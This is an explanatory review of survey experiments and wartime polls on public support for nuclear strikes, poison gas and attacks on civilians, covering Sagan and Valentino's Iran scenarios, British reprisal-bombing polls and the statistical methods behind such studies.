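# Survey experiments on public and elite willingness to abandon weapons restraint in war

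## What is a survey experiment, and what can it show about restraint in war?

Weapons restraint is when a state at war declines, for legal, moral or customary reasons, to use a weapon or strike a target, even though doing so might help it win. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how firmly ordinary people support this restraint by describing an imagined war to them, changing one detail at a time, and asking what their government should do. They want to know whether voters would object to using a forbidden weapon if it became useful in a war. Most of the evidence comes from Americans, and much of it concerns nuclear weapons. Questions about weapons that run on artificial intelligence (AI) are newer.

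Political scientists study voters' attitudes because leaders may fear them. An elected leader who expects the public to punish a nuclear strike has a reason not to order one, even without moral qualms. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a history of American nuclear policy, Tannenwald points out that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States held back in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, since neither enemy could have replied in kind. She argues that American leaders felt bound by an emerging norm, which was accompanied by widespread popular revulsion. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog (2025) describes an experiment that gave British parliamentarians and American and British officials differing figures for public support for a nuclear strike, to see whether their own views changed. But the public might also favor nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, an influential American policy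 paper of 1950, whose drafters thought American voters would probably back their government if it fought the Soviets with nuclear weapons. If they were right, public opinion is unlikely to restrain leaders.

### The norms and the weapons in question

Two norms come up often in this research. Noncombatant immunity forbids deliberate attacks on civilians in war, whatever the weapon. The nuclear taboo is a proposed norm that makes using nuclear weapons close to unthinkable, even for a large military gain. Tannenwald defines it as "a powerful de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons" and locates it in people's beliefs about nuclear use. The taboo is distinct from the record of non-use since 1945, which deterrence or luck could also have produced.

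An attack can violate one of the two norms without violating the other. A small nuclear weapon dropped on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991 would have broken the nuclear taboo but killed few civilians. The American firebombing of Tokyo in the Second World War killed huge numbers of civilians with conventional weapons. Dill, Sagan and Valentino's *Kettles of Hawks* therefore studies opinion on both norms in the United States, Britain, France and Israel.

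Discussing military AI requires three more terms. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. An example is a drone that patrols a stretch of road and picks which truck to hit. Decision support is AI that analyses information or suggests targets and plans while a human decides, such as software that ranks the trucks and leaves the choice to an officer. A survey respondent's rejection of autonomous weapons therefore doesn't show what they think of decision support. Human control means a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a list of targets, and no way to check it, formally makes the decision but has little control.

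### How the method works

In an ordinary poll, researchers ask everyone the same question and report the share who gave each answer. They might find that 45% of a country would back a certain strike, but they cannot easily establish why. Supporters and opponents differ in age, party, religion and much else, and any of these differences could explain their answers.

A survey experiment gets round this by randomly assigning what each participant reads. Researchers can then treat differences between groups as effects of what they read, plus some random noise, according to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide by the research network EGAP. In an early example from 1940, the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked 3,000 Americans one of two questions, according to lecture slides for *QTM 385*, a course on experimental methods. Of those asked whether the United States should do more to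 help England and France, 13% said yes. Adding the words "in their fight against Hitler" to the question raised the share to 22% among those who heard that version.

Studies of weapons restraint usually follow four steps:

1. A computer assigns each respondent to a group at random. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in every respect, including those that nobody thought to measure.
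2. Each group reads a vignette, a short invented story that often takes the form of a news report. The versions are identical except for the detail under study, for instance how many soldiers will die if the war goes on.
3. Everyone answers the same outcome question, such as whether to launch the strike.
4. The researchers compare the groups' average answers. The difference is the treatment effect.

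In an invented example, 1,000 people read about a war in which their army could end a siege by striking a town. Half of them read that 50 soldiers will die if the army carries on without the strike, and the other half read that 5,000 will. Support for the strike is 40% in the first group and 52% in the second, so the treatment effect is 52 − 40 = 12 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be due to chance, since another random split of the same people would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one split to the next. For a difference between two shares, it is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 500), which is about 0.031, or 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 6 points. The plausible range for the true effect is therefore roughly 6 to 18 points, which excludes zero,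 so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would have been nearly 14 points, and chance could plausibly have explained the same 12-point gap.

The 12-point difference is also a net figure. It could mean that 12 people in every hundred would say yes only when 5,000 lives are at stake, or that 15 would switch to yes at the higher number while 3 would switch to no. Each person read only one version, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

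It is easy to confuse random assignment with random sampling. Assignment makes the comparison between groups fair; sampling determines whom the respondents can stand for. Mutz, in *Population-Based Survey Experiments* (2011), advocates combining the two, by running experiments on random samples of a whole population. Many studies of weapons use recruit from paid online panels instead, which is cheaper. In such a study the 12-point effect is sound for the people who took part, but the 52% is a shaky estimate of what the nation thinks. (Whether anyone would answer the same way in a real war is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

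### Preference and approval

Researchers ask the outcome question in two main ways. They ask which option respondents would choose (preference) or whether respondents would support a leader who had chosen a particular option (approval). A voter who would rather continue a ground war than use a nuclear weapon might still support the president after a nuclear strike. This voter would oppose the strike on a preference question but support it on an approval question.

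The gap can also be in the opposite direction if the survey forces people to choose between two things they dislike. For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin recruited 1,046 American adults online in January 2023 and described a conflict pitting Japan against China and Russia. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible American strikes on a munitions factory. For each pair, they rated their support for both strikes on a five-point scale, from strong disapproval to strong approval, and then picked the one they would prefer if they had to choose.

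Respondents had to choose one strike from each pair, even if they disapproved of both, so half of all the strikes were chosen by design. Respondents approved of only about 23% of the strikes, going by the averages that Allison and colleagues report. They chose the nuclear strike in 32.7% of the pairings that included one, but their average rating for a nuclear strike was "somewhat disapprove". Because they could not reject both options, the 32.7% figure does not show that a third of Americans want nuclear strikes. Approval is the more useful measure of whether voters would punish a leader, while preference is better for finding out what people would do if the decision were theirs.

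### Varying several things at once

An experiment that varies one detail can show that the detail matters, but not how much it matters compared with others. A conjoint experiment, such as the one in *Too brutal for war*, varies several features at once and estimates how much each one matters. In that study, a computer randomly chose the target (Chinese or Russian), the weapon (nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber), the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people). These options make 2 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible strikes, too many to give each its own group.

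The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the combinations those others can take. In the comparison of nuclear with conventional weapons here, the other features are target, success and deaths, which have twelve combinations. The effect is the difference in support between the nuclear and conventional versions of each combination, averaged over all twelve. The same calculation works for approval ratings.

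On the five-point approval scale, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered support for a strike by 0.91 points, while raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased it by 0.18. The switch to a nuclear weapon therefore had about five times as large an effect, which a simple poll could not have shown.

Such weights depend on which alternatives the researchers chose to offer. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties had the strongest influence, and 71.4% of respondents called the number of deaths very important, compared with 57.6% for weapon type. But on the approval scale, raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered support by 0.57, less than switching to a nuclear weapon did. The two factors might well have ranked differently with a wider or narrower range of deaths.

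A subtler difficulty arises when one feature changes what people believe about another. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, point out that a conjoint estimates the effect of a feature with the others held fixed, while the total effect may be what matters. People surely recoil from nuclear weapons partly because they expect enormous numbers of dead. Stating the death toll is meant to remove that part of the effect, but here it probably removed only some of it, because "a massive amount" of deaths may suggest a far higher toll after a nuclear strike than after a conventional one. Moving from "some" to "a massive amount" of deaths cut approval by 0.72 for conventional strikes but by only about 0.30 for nuclear ones, which suggests that many respondents may have assumed mass death as soon as they read the weapon's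 name.

### "Never" and "not unless it saves our soldiers"

People who say no to a nuclear strike may object unconditionally, or they may object unless it would save their own country's soldiers or a conventional attack would fail. A single poll question counts both groups together, although only the unconditional objectors can be relied on in a crisis.

An experiment can separate conditional from unconditional objectors by telling each group of respondents that the strike would save a different number of soldiers. Support would stay close to zero at every number if all objections were unconditional, and would start low and climb towards 100% if all were conditional. If the public included both kinds of objector, support would rise and then level off, and the people still refusing at the highest number would include all the unconditional objectors.

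*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 2,957 American adults from an online panel, recruited to include equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It used a scenario by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about an imagined war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that the United States expected to win and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 13.8% when the scenario did not mention American deaths to 50% when the ground war would kill 40,000 American troops. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

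The researchers surveyed the group with no stated American deaths about five weeks after the others, so assignment to that group was not strictly random. Support for a nuclear strike rose even without counting that group. A little over a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike when 100 American lives were at stake, and support for the smaller strike was nearly 30 points higher when the number was 40,000. So roughly a quarter to a third of this sample held an objection that enough American deaths could remove.

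At most half of respondents would say "never", since some of the 50 per cent who still refused might have approved at 400,000 deaths, or after a nuclear attack on an American city. They did not all refuse on moral grounds. Some wrote that killing civilians was unacceptable, while others feared that American use would make other countries feel free to do the same. Dill and Schubiger distinguish three logics that can lie behind support for force: an instrumental one concerned with military effectiveness, a moral one concerned with individual rights, and one that follows the demands of international law. Researchers cannot tell from a yes or no alone which of these a respondent had in mind.

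Some objections depended on the list of options. Later in the survey, everyone chose again among the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million. Among the 1,482 people who had first seen only the larger strike, 169 who had refused it now accepted the smaller one, and total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support was now 32.2%. Because both groups now had the same choices and had been randomly assigned their first question, the gap of almost 8 points (with a margin of error of about 3.5) must come largely from that earlier question. One respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain".

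How much it damages the nuclear taboo if support for nuclear use rises with its military usefulness depends on how strictly one defines "taboo". In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, which varied with the weapons' military usefulness, and showed few signs of considering their use "unthinkable". This is strong evidence against a taboo in the strict sense, at least among the American public. Tannenwald makes a weaker claim, calling the taboo "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition" and arguing that norms make some actions less likely without ruling them out. Her version is consistent with a public that accepts a nuclear strike only when many of its own soldiers' lives are at stake, but such a public would restrain a leader in a war with heavy casualties much less than the word "taboo" suggests.

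## What did the public want during the bombing campaigns of the Second World War?

Pollsters in Britain and the United States asked about forbidden weapons and the bombing of civilians long before anyone ran an experiment on the subject. Their respondents were living through the war they were asked about. Many had relatives in combat, and some in Britain were being bombed themselves. But because these polls were not experiments, they are better evidence of what people wanted than of why.

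### British opinion on reprisal bombing

Holman (2012), in *Bomb back, and bomb hard*, argues that most British people wanted the Royal Air Force to bomb German civilians in return for the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. He draws on letters to newspapers, opinion polls and government reports on morale. The British are better remembered for meeting the bombing with stoicism and humor.

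In October 1940, the British Institute of Public Opinion asked people whether, "in view of the indiscriminate German bombing of this country", they would approve of similar raids on Germany's civilians. Of about 2,100 respondents, 46% approved and 46% disapproved, according to *Vox pops — I* (2011), a post on Holman's blog Airminded. In April 1941 the institute put a plainer question, without the reminder of German bombing, to about 2,200 people. This time 54% approved and 37% disapproved.

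Holman distrusts the October sample because only 46% of it were women, compared with 55% in April. That imbalance suggests a poor sample, but it can't explain the rise. A 9-point increase in the share of women would add 8 points to approval only if women were nearly 90 points more favorable than men. The change of wording probably made the rise smaller, since the October question had reminded people of a reason to retaliate. Support for bombing German civilians therefore very likely grew over the winter.

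In April the interviewers also recorded people's reasons. The most common was revenge, with 37% of the sample saying that the Germans deserved it or should have a taste of it. Only 10% said that bombing civilians would shorten the war, stop the raids on Britain or break German morale. Among opponents, 15% objected that it would make Britain as bad as Hitler or that one shouldn't kill women and children, and 18% gave mostly practical objections, such as that it would waste bombs or "only come back on us". Revenge fits none of the three logics that Dill and Schubiger distinguish (military effectiveness, individual rights and law). An experiment that varies only the military benefits of a strike would therefore miss the reason most supporters gave in this poll.

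In May 1941 the *News Chronicle*, a British newspaper, published a regional breakdown, probably of the same poll:

| Region | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner London | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Midlands | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Outer London and South East | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Glasgow and Clydeside | 54% | 43% | 4% |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| North Riding, Cumberland and Westmorland | 76% | 15% | 9% |

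The newspaper concluded that support was almost inversely proportional to the bombing a region had suffered. The psychologist P. E. Vernon went further, writing in October 1941 that heavily bombed people "are not generally in favor of reprisals" and citing several surveys. Airminded's *The other vector* (2012) points out that one of them was presumably this poll. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organization Mass-Observation, also held that bombed people did not want reprisals. Airminded's *Who said that?* (2011) quotes a passage in which he blames Lord Beaverbrook's newspapers for playing up a public clamor for vengeance and attributing it to the "People of Coventry".

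The table doesn't support the stronger claim. As Holman notes, opponents outnumbered supporters only in inner London, and by only 2 points. If each region had about 300 respondents, the margin of error on each figure would be nearly 6 points, too large to distinguish inner London's result from an even split. The Midlands, which include Coventry, favored reprisals by 9 points.

The weaker claim, that people in bombed areas were less keen, looks sound, because the 31-point gap between inner London and the far north is much too large to be chance. It is less clear that the bombing caused the gap, since Londoners differed from the rural north in many other ways and also had more to fear if Germany hit back. Time's *In the Air*, a report on the October poll, guessed that the raid on Coventry that November had since changed the balance of opinion. Nationally it did change, but the Midlands remained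 among the regions least in favor.

### American opinion on bombing and poison gas

Americans had few doubts about bombing the enemy, though they faced almost no bombing at home. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two-thirds of them favored indiscriminate bombing, according to the History News Network. Hatred of Japan partly explains this. Valentino (2016), in *Moral Character or Character of War?*, cites a 1944 poll in which 13% of Americans, asked what to do with Japan as a country, chose "kill all Japanese". But he also notes that there was virtually no public opposition to the bombing of German civilians, which killed nearly as many people as the American bombing of Japan.

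Poison gas met much more resistance. When Gallup asked Americans whether they would approve of using it against the Japanese "if it would shorten the war in the Pacific", 75% disapproved in September 1944, 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June 1945, according to the National WWII Museum. In those nine months American forces fought the battles of Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and nearly 12,500 Americans died at Okinawa. The historian Barton Bernstein writes in American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) that support for gas was near 40% by the middle of 1945.

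This polling resembles the later experiments more closely than any other from the war. It asked about a weapon that most people considered illegitimate but that offered a military advantage, at a time when the respondents' own soldiers were dying in growing numbers. Opposition to using it fell by 21 points. Similarly, support for a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iran rose when researchers raised the number of American deaths at stake.

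The difference is that nobody controlled what else changed in 1945. Germany surrendered in May, which ended the danger that it would answer with gas in Europe, and fear of retaliation had been one of the public's reasons for opposing gas. That can't fully explain the trend, because opposition had already dropped 10 points by March, when Germany was still fighting. (By then, of course, many Americans could see that Germany was losing.)

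These figures also don't show how much a promise to save American soldiers would have added to public support. The March question mentioned a shorter war but not fewer American deaths, which respondents had to infer.

In June 1945 the Army's Operations Division proposed "a program of education" to tell the public that gas was no worse than flamethrowers or napalm and could save soldiers' lives. The planners wrote that the program "will overcome this prejudice", but the war ended before anyone could test their prediction.

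A majority of Americans still rejected the use of gas in June 1945, after months of firebombing had killed enormous numbers of Japanese civilians. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wanted to use gas mainly on dug-in soldiers and argued that it was no less humane than phosphorus. His plan would have killed far fewer civilians than the firebombing did. Americans in 1945 seem to have held to the rule against gas more firmly than to noncombatant immunity.

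Americans had heard the rule against gas warfare from President Roosevelt, who declared in 1943 that gas was "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind" and promised not to use it first. Winston Churchill took the rule less seriously. He told his advisers in 1944 that everyone had used gas in the previous war, when people regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden, and that the change since then was "simply a question of fashion".

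### The atomic bombings

From August 24 to 29, 1945, Gallup asked Americans about the atomic bombing of Japanese cities, and 85% approved while 10% disapproved. By then the emperor had announced Japan's surrender, so respondents knew the war was over and had good reason to think the bombs had ended it. When Americans were asked about gas in June, and about 40% supported using it, the war was still going on and they couldn't know whether gas would end it. The gap between the two results therefore exaggerates how differently Americans felt about the two weapons.

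Gallup's question also measured approval of something already done. In two polls that September, respondents instead chose what they would have preferred from several options. The National Opinion Research Center asked people what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. According to Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015), 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities in general, 26% would have dropped the bomb where nobody lived and 4% would not have used it.

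The other poll, by Elmo Roper for *Fortune* magazine, offered four positions. Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, printed the results, and Valentino put nearly the same question to Americans about 67 years later:

| What the United States should have done | *Fortune*, 1945 | Valentino's repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 19.8% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated area first, then one on a city if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% | 29.9% |
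| Bombed two cities, as it did | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.5% |
| Don't know | 5.5% | 17.6% |

The difference between Gallup's 85% and *Fortune*'s 54% probably reflects the different answers the two polls offered. Valentino treats it as a fall in support within a month, but the 23% in *Fortune*'s poll who wanted many more bombs would surely have told Gallup that they approved, which brings the total to 76%. Some of those who wanted a demonstration first may have approved as well.

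In each of the two September polls, 23% of respondents wanted more destruction, which is the most startling result. The polls differed more on the milder options. About 30% of the research center's respondents would have spared cities, but only 18% of *Fortune*'s chose no bombs or a demonstration first, although *Fortune*'s demonstration option still allowed for bombing a city afterwards.

These answers depended on what people thought would have happened without the bomb. Only 8.4% of *Fortune*'s respondents believed that Japan would have surrendered just as soon, and more than half thought it would have held out for at least another six months.

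### How far to trust the early polls

Pollsters in the 1940s generally used quota samples. The head office told interviewers how many men, women and people of each economic level to find, and interviewers chose the individuals themselves, tending to pick people who were easy to approach. American firms wanted to predict elections, so they aimed to sample voters rather than all adults. Their samples therefore included few Black Southerners, whom the Southern states largely kept from voting. The usual margins of error assume random selection and are too small for such polls.

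*Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), an American Historical Association discussion pamphlet, reported critics' view that no sample, however careful, could reflect the full range of ideas among 138 million Americans. Still, a flawed sample could easily have made a narrow British majority look like a tie, but it could hardly have made an evenly divided country look split 85% to 10%.

Respondents' limited knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Wartime governments censored the news, and British officials described their raids on German cities as attacks on military and industrial targets, though the British polls did at least name "the civilian population" as the target. Americans who answered in August and September 1945 had seen little of what the atomic bombs did to people on the ground, and the occupation authorities in Japan restricted reporting from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. John Hersey's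 account of six survivors, which reached a mass American readership, came out a year later. The 1945 figures therefore record how people judged a victory, and we can't infer from them how the same people would have judged the burns and radiation sickness.

### Why approval has fallen since

Approval of the atomic bombings had dropped to 53% when Gallup asked again in 1990, and it stayed between 53% and 59% in four more Gallup surveys up to 2005, according to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025). Pew's own survey in 2015 found that 56% of Americans considered the bombings justified and 34% did not. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,044 adults, 35% called the bombings justified, 31% said they were not and a third were unsure.

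Much of that last drop comes from the 2025 survey offering "not sure" as an answer, which the 2015 survey did not. Among people who took a side, the share calling the bombings justified was 56 ÷ (56 + 34), or 62%, in 2015 and 35 ÷ (35 + 31), or 53%, in 2025. If the unsure would have split like everyone else, the fall is 9 points rather than 21. The new option also affects comparisons between groups. Men were far more likely than women to call the bombings justified (51% to 20%), but 43% of women chose "not sure", about twice the share of men.

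The long decline since 1945 is still real, because Valentino found it using nearly the original wording. Some scholars take it as a sign that a nuclear taboo has spread. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, a summary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls this reading "too simplistic" and argues that Americans still favor whatever wins the war and saves American lives. Valentino accepts that moral views have shifted somewhat, but he attributes much of the decline to lower stakes, since recent wars have killed far fewer American troops.

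Approval of the bombings could fall over time even if people's moral rules stayed the same. People judge the bombings against what they think would have happened otherwise. In 1945 that was the death of more Americans, perhaps including a son or a brother. Today Americans know of that alternative mostly from textbooks, if at all. In a 1995 poll reported by the Association for Asian Studies, 35% of Americans did not know that Hiroshima was the first target of an atomic bomb. Someone who has always thought it right to bomb a city to save enough American soldiers could approve of Hiroshima in 1945 and doubt it today.

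Americans' answers also changed quickly from one war to the next. In August 1950, with American-led forces facing possible defeat in Korea, Gallup found 60% against using the atomic bomb there and 28% in favor. Most of these people had been adults in 1945, so a new generation with different morals can't explain the change. A new norm could explain it if it had formed within five years, but so could the lower stakes in Korea or the fact that the Soviet Union now had its own bomb.

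Valentino's repeat of the *Fortune* question also suggests that much of the new opposition is conditional. Excluding "don't knows", 76% of his respondents chose an option that involved bombing at least one city or being ready to do so if a demonstration failed, compared with 95% in 1945. Outright opponents grew from 5% to 24%, a sizable minority. Experimenters have since tried to recreate the stakes of 1945 by describing a modern war that presents a similar choice.

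Distance from the war doesn't explain everything, however. The share of Japanese who called the atomic bombings justified also fell, from 29% in a 1991 newspaper survey to 14% in Pew's 2015 survey, and fading fear for American soldiers can't explain that drop. In Gallup's 2005 poll, 80% of Americans believed that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of using them, so at least 23% believed the bombs had saved American lives and still did not approve.

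## Would people accept nuclear strikes or civilian deaths to save their own soldiers?

In 2015, only 46% of Americans still thought the atomic bombing of Japan had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). That July, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical war that posed much the same dilemma. Of those given the option of dropping a nuclear weapon on a city to spare American soldiers, 56% chose it.

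Saving their own soldiers is the most obvious reason people might support a nuclear strike or one that kills civilians, but they might also want to win the war or punish the enemy. The motive matters because a public that cares only about its soldiers should lose interest in forbidden weapons once those soldiers are safe.

### A nuclear weapon that works better

*Atomic Aversion*, by Press, Sagan and Valentino, used a scenario that did not involve soldiers. American respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians, so the versions differed only in the military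 advantage of using the nuclear weapon.

Fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both weapons were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear weapon was twice as likely to work. More respondents approved of a nuclear strike than preferred one, because many who would have chosen conventional missiles would still support a president who had used nuclear ones.

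In the last version, about half of the respondents rejected the nuclear strike, even though this left the laboratory with a 55% chance of surviving rather than 10%. That looks like more than a weak aversion, but their reasons seem to have been mostly practical. Press and colleagues found that opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. People with that objection can weigh it against the immediate danger, and might well give it up in a war that was going badly.

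### Hiroshima restaged in Iran

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) describes a hypothetical war in which Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. More than 10,000 American service members have died by the time the president must choose between two options (Preble 2017, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*). The army can march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 American soldiers, or the air force can strike an Iranian city to try to shock the government into surrender.

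Sagan and Valentino varied the type of strike that respondents could choose over a ground invasion. In one group, 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians. In another, 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill just as many, as the two researchers recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* Since the death tolls were the same, the 11-point gap measures how much support the strike lost by being nuclear. A majority still preferred the nuclear strike, and an even larger majority, two-thirds, was willing to kill 100,000 civilians with conventional weapons to intimidate the enemy government.

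In a third version, the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. This was the only strike that fewer than half of respondents preferred to the invasion. Approval hardly changed, though, and the difference was statistically insignificant. Sagan said at Harvard that about 60% supported the decision to kill 100,000 and "still almost 60 percent" supported the decision to kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

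Sagan called the approval figure for 2 million deaths the study's "most shocking finding", and most people quote it. If fewer than half of respondents preferred the strike and at least 59% approved of it, then at least 9 in every 100 approved of a strike they would not have ordered themselves. Some of them may have been giving a wartime president the benefit of the doubt. The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how many Americans would turn on a president who killed 2 million Iranians, but a poor guide to how many want to do so. Sagan and Valentino were mainly interested in the president, and they concluded that the public was unlikely to be a serious constraint on one. They also described the public's support for noncombatant immunity as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", a description critics have disputed using a new survey.

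The two researchers considered their test conservative, because no invented news story can recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. A real war might increase support, as they thought, but only evidence from real wars, such as the one with Iran in 2026, can show whether it does.

Support was lower in the 2024 survey for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, where the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians reached 50% support only at 40,000 American deaths, twice as many as in the 2015 story. Americans may have changed their minds in nine years, but much of the difference is probably due to the sample, which came from an online panel. About 85% of respondents had at least some college education, and nearly half were Democrats, who were much less likely than Republicans to choose the strike. The finding that support rises with American deaths therefore seems more reliable than the finding that a majority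 would choose to bomb.

### How many civilians for one soldier?

Armies face a smaller version of this dilemma all the time, because tactics that protect soldiers, such as shelling a village instead of searching it, often kill more civilians. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) write in *Inconstant Care* that prevailing theories suggest that in Western democracies, deaths in either group reduce public support for a war. If so, a leader who wants to keep that support has to know how the public weighs soldiers' deaths against civilians'.

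In the Iran experiment, killing 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 soldiers means 5 civilian deaths for each soldier saved, and killing 2 million to save the same number means 100. Respondents to a 2014 survey of a representative sample of Americans, described on OpenGlobalRights, chose how to attack a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. Artillery would kill 200 civilians and put no Americans at risk, while a house-to-house assault would kill no civilians but lead to either 5 or 50 American deaths. Choosing artillery therefore meant accepting 40 civilian deaths for each American saved in the first case and 4 in the second.

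| Survey of Americans | American lives saved | Civilians killed | Civilians per soldier | Chose the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, nuclear, 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Afghan village, artillery, 2014 | 50 | 200 | 4 | nearly 75% |
| Iran, conventional, 2015 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 67% |
| Iran, nuclear, 2015 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 56% |
| Afghan village, artillery, 2014 | 5 | 200 | 40 | just under 50% |
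| Iran, nuclear, 2024 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 50 | 36% |
| Iran, nuclear, 2015 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 | under 50% |
| Iran, nuclear, 2024 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | just over 20% |

Support depends on how many soldiers an attack would save. In the Afghan village scenario, support for shelling dropped by about a third when it would save 5 soldiers instead of 50. Support also depends on the weapon, as the two rows at 5 to 1 show.

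The table shows how much Americans value a soldier's life only if we assume that respondents care about nothing except the number of deaths. Suppose such a respondent would sacrifice at most *w* foreign civilians to save one American soldier. This person chooses the 2015 strike if 20,000 × *w* is greater than the number of civilians it would kill, so *w* has to be above 5 for 100,000 deaths and above 100 for 2 million. Under that assumption, 56% of Americans valued one of their soldiers at more than five Iranian civilians.

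TFF's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a commentary on the study, infers that most Americans find it morally acceptable to kill 100 civilians to save one soldier. The data don't support this. Most respondents preferred losing 20,000 soldiers to killing 2 million civilians. A majority would still have approved of a president who chose to kill the civilians, but people can approve of a president's decision without finding it morally acceptable.

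Even the more modest reading, that the majority valued one soldier's life above those of five civilians, has problems. If people had a fixed limit on how many civilian deaths they would accept to save a soldier, their answers should depend heavily on the ratio. In the 2024 survey, lowering the ratio from 1,000 civilians per soldier to 2.5 raised support by less than 30 points. When only 100 or 1,000 American lives were at stake, it made little difference whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Roughly a fifth of respondents would have killed 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers, or 20,000 for each soldier. It's hard to believe that so many people had considered that ratio and found it acceptable. More likely, they thought about the soldiers and barely took in the number of civilians. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes this to psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings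 to stop growing as the number of victims rises.

People also apparently place extra value on losing none of their own soldiers. In 2024, one group read that the strike would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and another that it would cut them from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, and the Iranian death toll was the same in both, but fewer people supported the first.

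Nor did everyone accept that the ground war would spare Iranians. Some respondents who chose the smaller strike argued that it would reduce deaths on both sides. If someone assumes that a march on Tehran would kill 60,000 civilians anyway, the strike adds only 40,000, and the price for 20,000 soldiers falls from 5 to 1 to 2 to 1. A person who expects the invasion to kill more than 100,000 Iranians could choose the bomb while valuing everyone equally. (Truman's defenders have long made this argument about Japan.)

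Refusing the strike is just as ambiguous. A respondent who values one American life as much as four Iranian lives will refuse a strike that kills five Iranians for each American saved. So will a respondent who values all lives equally, or one who thinks no number of soldiers saved could justify the attack. Some respondents who refused in 2024 wrote that soldiers had accepted the risk of dying and civilians had not, which is an argument about who may be put in danger rather than how many would die.

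A few respondents did compare the death tolls. One wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok" but that 2 million for 40,000 was not. Another found "the ratio of 5:1" easier to accept than 100 to 1. So some people do seem to have a limit on how many foreign deaths they would accept to save American lives, and support for the two strikes diverged once 8,000 or more American lives were at stake. But a majority at a given ratio includes both these people and others who never compared the numbers, so it doesn't show how many foreign deaths the average American would accept to save one American life.

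### Saving soldiers, winning and punishing

To test whether concern for soldiers alone could explain their results, Sagan and Valentino offered some respondents a way to save the soldiers without killing anyone. Iran would accept a peace deal in which Ayatollah Khamenei, its supreme leader, lost political power but stayed on as a spiritual leader and could not be prosecuted for war crimes. They modeled the offer on Truman's signal in 1945 that Japan's emperor could keep his throne. Respondents could take the deal, continue the ground war or launch a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians.

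The peaceful deal attracted 41.1% and the nuclear strike 40.3%. When the only alternative was an invasion, 56% had preferred the strike, so the deal reduced its support by a little over a quarter. This shift is what one would expect from people who mainly wanted to protect soldiers. But the strike saved no more American lives than the deal did, so the 40% who still preferred the strike were willing to kill 100,000 people for some other reason.

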